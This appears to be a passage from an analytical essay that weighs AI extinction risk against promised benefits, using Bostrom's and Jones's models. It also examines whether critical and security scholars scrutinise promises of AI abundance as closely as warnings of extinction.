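The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. If V0 is 100, V1 is 150 and the risk is 20%, building AI now is worth 120 on average, compared with 100 for never building it. Now suppose people could wait ten years and learn for certain whether the system was safe, but the wait would reduce the value of success to 145. They would build it in the 80% of cases where it was safe and do without it in the rest, for an average of 136. If they waited, learned nothing and built it anyway, the average would be 116, which is worse than building it now, so waiting is worthwhile in this example only because of what people learn.

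### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine. His 2026 paper considers only the interests of existing people.

He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. If the death rate at that age never rose, people would live about 1,400 years on average. The formula then gives a limit of 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%, and building superintelligence would increase life expectancy unless the chance of extinction exceeded that limit. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%, the same as for a world 1.5 times as good.

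The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the promise of 1,400 years, but even strong doubt about that promise leaves the acceptable risk high. If success has only a 5% chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise brings 60, the average is 127 years and the acceptable risk is still 69%. A very large benefit can dominate such a calculation even when it is unlikely, just as critics complain that extinction does.

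Most people don't value extra years that way. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, even with $10,000 added. By the formula, doubling should make a 50% risk just acceptable, and the money should make it worth taking. People who refuse must value the added years less than the years they already expect to live. When Bostrom allowed for a mild version of this preference, the best delays grew somewhat longer.

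*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is mostly about when to launch a superintelligence. In its simplest model, waiting makes the launch safer, but people continue to die of other causes in the meantime. The table, taken from the paper, shows the delay that gives existing people the longest average life.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
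| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 1% of its current level | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% of its current level | no delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% of its current level | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it is just under 19% after eight months. Waiting another year would reduce it by a little under two percentage points. But in this model 2.5% of people die each year, most of whom would have survived the launch, so waiting longer than eight months would lose more lives than it saved.

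The death rate of 2.5% is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets it by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, as though people were equally likely to die at any age. His own count of daily deaths implies a present rate of about 0.75%, which is lower because much of the world's population is young. If we change only the death rate in his formula to 0.75%, the best delay in this case grows from the eight months in his table to about eleven years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate would rise as these people aged, but it would still be years.

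He also accepts that better medicine from another source would change the answer. If people expected ageing to slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, he thinks they might reasonably wait fifty years to launch it. His example puts numbers on Hansson's test of alternative causes. The argument for haste is strong only if nothing else is likely to keep people alive.

Bostrom suggests moving quickly until a system is ready and then pausing briefly before using it widely, because researchers can learn more from the real system than from its predecessors. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

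The comparison with surgery also leaves out who decides. A heart patient chooses for himself, and if the operation fails, other people live on. Launching a superintelligence would risk the lives of people who had refused. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and the healthy, so a risk that suits a 70-year-old executive may be much too high for a 20-year-old. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who cared about their own survival should accept even more.

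### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones measures the benefit in consumption, what people can afford to use and enjoy, and asks how much extinction risk it could justify. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but adds a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used. People choose how long to use the AI. He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

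To compare consumption with survival, he needs a price for a year of life. Economists estimate this from how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death. In the United States it comes to about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% chance of losing that is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should start using AI. As they grow richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption. Once it reaches ten times their consumption, the 1% risk cancels out the 10% gain, and they should stop.

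When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones describes with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

| γ | Best length of use | Consumption grows to | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
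| 1 | 40 years | 55 times its present level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

If γ is 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years. If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never begin at either value of γ, because from the start the risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, which is more than the gain.

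Jones's second model is closer to a single decision to launch. People face the whole risk at once, and the largest acceptable risk is again one minus the ratio of the value without AI to the value with it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and in some versions people live 200 years. The table shows the largest acceptable risk in each case.

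| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, Jones's figures imply that even infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of only 7%. They put present wellbeing at 6 and the ceiling at 7, so infinite consumption would improve life by only a sixth. By the formula, the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the figure to 7%.

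Longer lives have no such ceiling in Jones's model, because an extra good year is worth as much as an earlier one, apart from a discount for the future of 1% a year. With a 1% yearly chance of dying as well, the value of future years falls by 2% a year. If AI halves the chance of dying, their value falls by only 1.5% a year, which makes the whole future a third more valuable. That gain alone justifies a 25% risk of extinction, and most of the figures for longer lives in the lower rows are only slightly higher. So for people whose wellbeing is near its ceiling, the promise of cures might justify a good deal of risk, but the promise of abundance justifies very little.

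The promise of longer lives has an even larger effect if people give the future more weight. When Jones discounted the future less, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth alone fell from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But the acceptable risk for infinite wealth and longer lives together rose from 30% to 91%. The apparent conflict with Bostrom's 2003 argument that a tiny reduction in risk is worth an enormous delay comes from different assumptions about waiting. People in Jones's model must launch now or never get longer lives, while Bostrom assumed that humanity could wait and still get the benefits.

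Jones acknowledges that spending on safety might reduce the risk, and that it might be best to delay until it does. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. In a correction of August 2025, Houlden reported that pausing was the best choice for some of the values he tried.

The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people think the two are different. If 800 million people died, the survivors could still have children and rebuild, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. Anyone who considers extinction worse for that reason should accept less risk than his tables allow.

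## Whether critical scholars examine promises as closely as warnings

Bostrom and Jones put AI's benefits and dangers into the same calculation. Critical scholars study how people come to believe claims about the future and act on them. Some of these scholars examine extinction warnings at length but hardly mention promises of cures or abundance, so they may be stricter with warnings than with promises.

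A scholar scrutinises promises and warnings evenly by asking the same questions about both. The most important questions in this debate are what evidence supports the claim, who profits if others believe it, who gains the power to decide, and who must live with the decision without having a say in it. The scholar need not write as much about promises as about warnings, or reach the same verdict on them, because the same questions can have different answers. But it would be uneven to reject Hubinger's 10% because nobody has seen an extinction and then accept Hassabis's golden age, which nobody has seen either. It would also be uneven to look for a profit motive only behind the warnings.

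### Eighty-one papers on extinction

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic journal articles on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for terms such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI", and found 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates, cut the remaining 188 to 110 after checking the abstracts, and kept 81 after reading the papers. At least two of the three read each of those 81.

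Many of the papers treated AI as a rival to humans and inferred general ability from its success in games and benchmarks. Many also described dangerous AI as conscious, sentient or autonomous, often without explaining how a machine would become so. The papers seldom defined AGI clearly. It was very common to calculate when AGI would arrive or how likely disaster was, and Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make a guess look objective. Almost none of the papers discussed what AI needs to develop, such as chips, money and a favourable political climate. The review concludes that the extinction scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to futures policymakers should prioritise. The phrase refers to problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

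These are good criticisms of many of the papers but weaker ones of the warning itself. For example, none of Carlsmith's six premises mentions consciousness. The review included only peer-reviewed work, so it left out the blogs, books and commentaries that it acknowledges dominate the debate. It also found that critics of the warnings seem to publish outside the databases it searched. The search took place almost two years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so the 81 papers could not have used that evidence.

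The review can't show that warnings are more speculative than promises, because it has nothing to compare them with. Its search terms would find a paper about promised cures only if the paper also mentioned extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. A paper that forecast abundance without mentioning chips or electricity would have the same fault as the papers in the sample, but the team wasn't looking for such papers.

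Bareis and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist, most of which would work just as well for promises. Its questions include whether the people making a claim have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI, and whether they consider who owns the infrastructure. A reader could ask both questions, as written, about Amodei's essay.

Bareis has also examined promises, in the four-country study of government AI strategies that he co-wrote. A scholar can treat promises and warnings evenly in separate papers if he applies the same standard to both, but here the standards differed somewhat. The earlier study examined how governments' visions shape their later actions, whereas the review mainly assesses whether the warnings are plausible.

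### Thiel, Andreessen and Vance

The review's introduction makes the implausible claim, without citing a source, that close ties among the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and JD Vance helped to move the extinction agenda to the centre of American policymaking. It also lists Thiel and Andreessen, along with Bostrom and others, as proponents who come from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

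Andreessen is a strange person to find on that list. He, Thiel and Vance have all opposed what people who warn of extinction want governments to do. Andreessen called preventing life-saving AI a form of murder. In their study of his manifesto, Oldenburg and Papyshev show that he dismisses cautious critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and treats concern about existential risk as harmful in itself. According to Lindsay, Thiel argues that frightening stories about AI and climate change prepare the way for a global tyranny, and he has named Yudkowsky as a candidate for the antichrist. Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

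The claim would be more plausible if "agenda" meant only the belief that AI will be immensely powerful, which Andreessen shares with Yudkowsky. But then the word would cover both people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up. The review's better example is Elon Musk, who called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and later allied himself with Donald Trump. Even so, their alliance doesn't show that Trump acted on the warning.

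A scholar who mistakenly counts Andreessen among the people spreading fear will probably not examine his claims as promises, and readers may blame Yudkowsky's side for policies that Andreessen wanted.

Belsunces Gonçalves's "Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence" has a similar problem. It describes cyberlibertarians as people who reject democratic regulation of markets and technology, then counts Yudkowsky among them, although he wants a worldwide moratorium. Both papers seem to group people more by their ideas and social circles than by what they ask governments to do. Some of these people did share funders and early enthusiasms, but a legislator voting on a bill needs to know who supports it.

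### Critics who examine both futures

Oldenburg and Papyshev come closest to asking the same questions about both futures. They chose one text for each of three camps. Andreessen's manifesto represents the accelerationists. "The Problem", a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, represents people who warn of extinction. The third text is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on the harm AI does now, especially to marginalised groups.

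Oldenburg and Papyshev asked of each text what future society would look like, who would win and lose, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much choice people still have. In MIRI's text, companies or states that control superintelligence briefly gain power before everyone loses. In Andreessen's, entrepreneurs drive progress and regulators obstruct it. DAIR wants communities to help design research, be paid for their part in it, and be able to refuse a technology outright. By including DAIR, Oldenburg and Papyshev also scrutinised the critics, which few other critics do.

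Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the camp's own remedy, and call this determinism. The word is too strong for MIRI. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse unless somebody repairs it is not a fatalist and may well be right, but you would have to inspect the bridge to find out. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare what the texts say about power and about winners and losers, but they do not ask whether the forecasts are true.

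The study, which describes itself as a snapshot, also has a very small sample of one text per camp. MIRI argues for a policy, Andreessen tries to inspire builders, and DAIR explains how it does research, so some of the differences between the texts may come from their purposes instead of the camps' beliefs.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also look for both futures in government policy. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a threshold for regulation at 10^26 operations of computation in training, and they object that this equates size with danger. They also object to President Trump's order on removing barriers to AI, which treats AI as a race and regulation as an obstacle to winning it. But they concede that they don't know whether or how the camps' ideas reached the officials, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

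Belsunces Gonçalves examines a wider range of claims and identifies nine kinds of uncertainty about AGI. Four concern what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it would arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. The paper classes both abundance and extinction as "sociotechnical fictions", products of the imagination that people present with the authority of science.

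This approach works well for questions about interests. For example, Worldcoin, another of Sam Altman's ventures, offers a system of identity and finance for a world transformed by AI. Altman could therefore profit both from building advanced AI and from selling protection against some of its effects. A scholar who looked only at his promises, or only at his warnings, would miss one of these interests.

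The paper handles evidence less well. It reports that researchers disagree about whether anyone can build AGI, which is the most important question here. But it later assumes the answer, stating that AGI is not technically feasible and using this to explain why AGI is a fiction. This assumption counts equally against promises and warnings.

*Insidious Imaginaries*, by the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2026), covers predictions of both AI's benefits and its risks, but concentrates on the study of existential risk and on effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has funded much of the work on dangers from AI. The paper treats techno-utopianism as part of the movement's ideology. Many effective altruists do hope for a wonderful future with AI, but Vance and Andreessen make promises without belonging to the movement. A critic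 who approaches promises through effective altruism will tend to overlook people like them.

### Security scholars

None of these critics mainly studies security. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil assess technologies, Oldenburg works in the philosophy of AI, and Grba published his paper through a conference on computation and aesthetics. If they all examined promises and warnings unevenly, we could infer little from that about critical security studies.

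*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) is the most conventional security study of AI in this group, and it is about the United States. The researchers labelled passages in 25 texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the news media. They used 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code occurred and which ones appeared together.

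They found that officials presented AI both as a threat and as a risk, a distinction Hobson and Corry draw. Officials who spoke of threats named enemies and called for exceptional measures, while those who spoke of risks asked for precautions. The table shows how much of the coding in two government documents went to a typical threat code and a typical risk code.

| Document | Militarization | Regulation |
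|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, interim report (2019) | 10.67% | 3.34% |
| President Biden's executive order (2023) | 1.60% | 20.32% |

The commission's report also referred to China 696 times, while most of the technical organisations spoke of danger to humanity as a whole. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments should manage AI's risks through ordinary regulation where they can, because the language of threats encourages secrecy and rivalry. In 2024, for instance, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI faster.

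The study carefully examines who gains power from talk of danger, but it doesn't examine who gains power from talk of benefits. "Benefit" was one of the codes used for the texts, and it occurred together with "risk" 40 times, compared with 145 times for "security" and "risk". The article reports these numbers in a table but doesn't discuss them. Hobson and Corry also didn't discuss AI's promised benefits when they criticised efforts to secure humanity against extinction, though Amoore, who wrote about counter-terrorism, paid close attention to the companies that sold the software.

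Lindsay, who teaches at Georgia Tech and writes about cybersecurity and war, criticises both the utopian promises and the warnings of extinction. He finds people on every side who stand to gain. AI companies would profit from AGI, and they also advocate safety rules that would burden smaller competitors. Defence contractors and procurement offices benefit when people fear that China or Russia will build superintelligence first.

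Lindsay also accuses the people who tell stories about AGI of contradicting themselves. He invokes the principle of explosion, a rule of logic which holds that anyone who accepts both a statement and its opposite can prove anything. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true for any Q. If P is also false, Q must be true. His main example is a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, which claims both that AI will largely determine order in the world and that it is a destabilising force.

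The logic is sound, but the example is not a strict contradiction. Nuclear weapons arguably helped to keep order between the superpowers while making a single mistake far more dangerous. Hassabis predicts a golden age and Yudkowsky predicts everyone's death, but neither contradicts himself, so one of them could be right.

Lindsay dismisses AGI partly on the grounds that computers don't care about anything. This is a weak argument against either paradise or apocalypse, since a machine that cares about nothing might still design a drug or break into a server. He also writes less about the people who have no say in AI's development than about those who profit from it. But he clearly criticizes the promises too.

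Security scholars had already studied promises about other technologies. Smith (2022), in *Quantum Technology Hype and National Security*, compares hype with the exaggeration of threats and with securitization. He studies quantum technology, which enthusiasts expect to transform computers, sensors and communications. According to the Cato Institute's *Quantum Technology Hype and National Security*, a summary of a talk he gave, such expectations can shape military research and the threats people perceive, and can hide the gap between what a device is supposed to do and what it does.

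Smith's subject shows why security scholars can be hard to sort by the future they study. A quantum computer that could break an enemy's codes is a promise to the army that expects to own it and a threat to everyone else. The same is true of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, wrote in 2024 that AGI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify his essay as a warning about a threat to the United States, and note that his business may influence his views. They could also have examined the essay as a promise to investors and generals.

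The geographer Ben Anderson (2007) studied hope directly in *Hope for nanotechnology*, which examines two British government reports on nanotechnology, one from the Ministry of Defence. He treats opportunities and threats as the same kind of thing, because neither exists yet and officials have to make both real to themselves by anticipating them. Scholars therefore had a way to study the two together long before the present argument about AI.

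### Why there might be an imbalance

The simplest explanation for the neglect of promises is that security studies was built to study threats. Securitization starts from a claim about survival, and someone who promises a cure makes no such claim. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined a 2024 speech by the US secretary of state at an event about using AI for sustainable development. They found no threat, no enemy and nothing in need of protection, so they classified the speech as ordinary politics. The classification is correct, but scholars can't use the theory to explain anything more about the speech. They can apply it to a promise mainly when the speaker also warns of a danger, as Vance did with hostile foreign powers.

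The study of sociotechnical imaginaries has the opposite limitation. It focuses on desirable futures, so it covers promises but not warnings of extinction. Oldenburg and Papyshev had to broaden the concept to include MIRI.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) uses it in the standard way, on Altman's claim that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". The paper argues that this is a moral justification rather than a prediction, and that it presents the people building AI as acting for humanity instead of for a company. This answers the question about power well, but Altman's sentence is also a prediction, and it may be false. Scholars who specialise in promises can fail to ask what evidence supports them, just as easily as scholars of threats can overlook promises.

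Scholars may also still be criticising the dominant claims of 2023, because academic work takes a long time to write and publish. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament. The review by Bareis and colleagues starts from these events but appeared in January 2026. By then Vance had given his speech in Paris and American policy had moved towards the promises. If this delay explains the focus on warnings, we should expect more criticism of promises over the next few years.

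Political sympathies could also play a part, but rivalry is a more likely cause. Many critics of AI distrust rich technology companies, which gives them at least as much reason to attack Andreessen as Yudkowsky. People who warn of extinction and people who study present harms both want legislators to regulate AI, but they want different rules, and they compete for some of the same research money. Andreessen opposes both groups but doesn't compete with them for regulation or research money. Bareis and colleagues argue that attention to one possible future takes attention from other problems, but any claim that this affects which papers scholars write is a guess about their motives.

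Researchers can also sympathise with the warnings. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells disclose that they work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded their study. They criticise how officials talk about danger, but mostly take for granted that the danger is serious. Their findings need the same checking as a study of AI's benefits funded by a technology company.

### Is a division of labour a bias?

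A scholar who writes only about warnings can reply that this reflects specialisation rather than bias, since other people study promises. Sociologists such as van Lente and Beckert have studied technological promises for decades. *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* describes how speculative claims gave that field legitimacy when it was still mostly an aspiration. For AI, *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) draws on several disciplines to criticise common stories about the technology, though it describes itself as a spotlight rather than a systematic survey.

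This is a good reply to anyone who demands that every article cover everything, because specialists know their subject better and readers can combine their work. It also describes the evidence better than the charge that academics have ignored the promises.

A specialist who has studied only one of two futures shouldn't compare them. Bareis and colleagues can conclude from their sample that many papers about extinction are poorly argued. Anyone who used their review to claim that governments should trust promises more than warnings would need a similar review of the promises. Bareis and colleagues make no such claim, and they want governments to regulate AI's present harms. But a minister who opposed all regulation could quote the review's phrase "wishful worries" and leave out the rest.

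A division of labour can also mean that some questions go unasked. Suppose a government exempted data centres from environmental review on the grounds that AI would cure cancer. A scholar of securitization would look for a declared threat and find none. A scholar of imaginaries could explain why the vision of a cure was so attractive, but might not ask which ordinary rules officials had set aside or who had lost the right to object. Security scholars have long experience with these questions and would only have to ask them about promises as well as threats.

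### What a count would need

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often security scholars examine promises and warnings about AI. Before ChatGPT appeared, Smith wrote that scholars rarely connect hype with security studies, but this was an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

The works described here were hand-picked, and searches for "existential risk" or "securitization" mostly turn up studies of danger. Lindsay, Smith and Anderson show that people who write about security sometimes examine promises, but the sample can't show how common this is, particularly since only Lindsay was writing about AI.

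A proper count would start with every article on AI in a fixed set of security journals over, say, five years. Two readers would separately record which futures each article discussed and which of the four questions it raised. They would need to record the questions because the number of articles alone doesn't show how closely scholars examine each future. Suppose they found 60 articles on warnings and 20 on promises, and that all four questions were raised in 15 of the 60 and 10 of the 20. Scholars would then be examining promises less often but more closely, with 50% of the articles on promises raising all four questions, against 25% of those on warnings.

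The readers would also need to know how often officials used each kind of claim. If ministers cited extinction three times as often as abundance, it would be reasonable for scholars to publish three times as many articles about extinction. Since ministers' favourite claims change, the readers would have to compare each year's articles with speeches from a year or two earlier.
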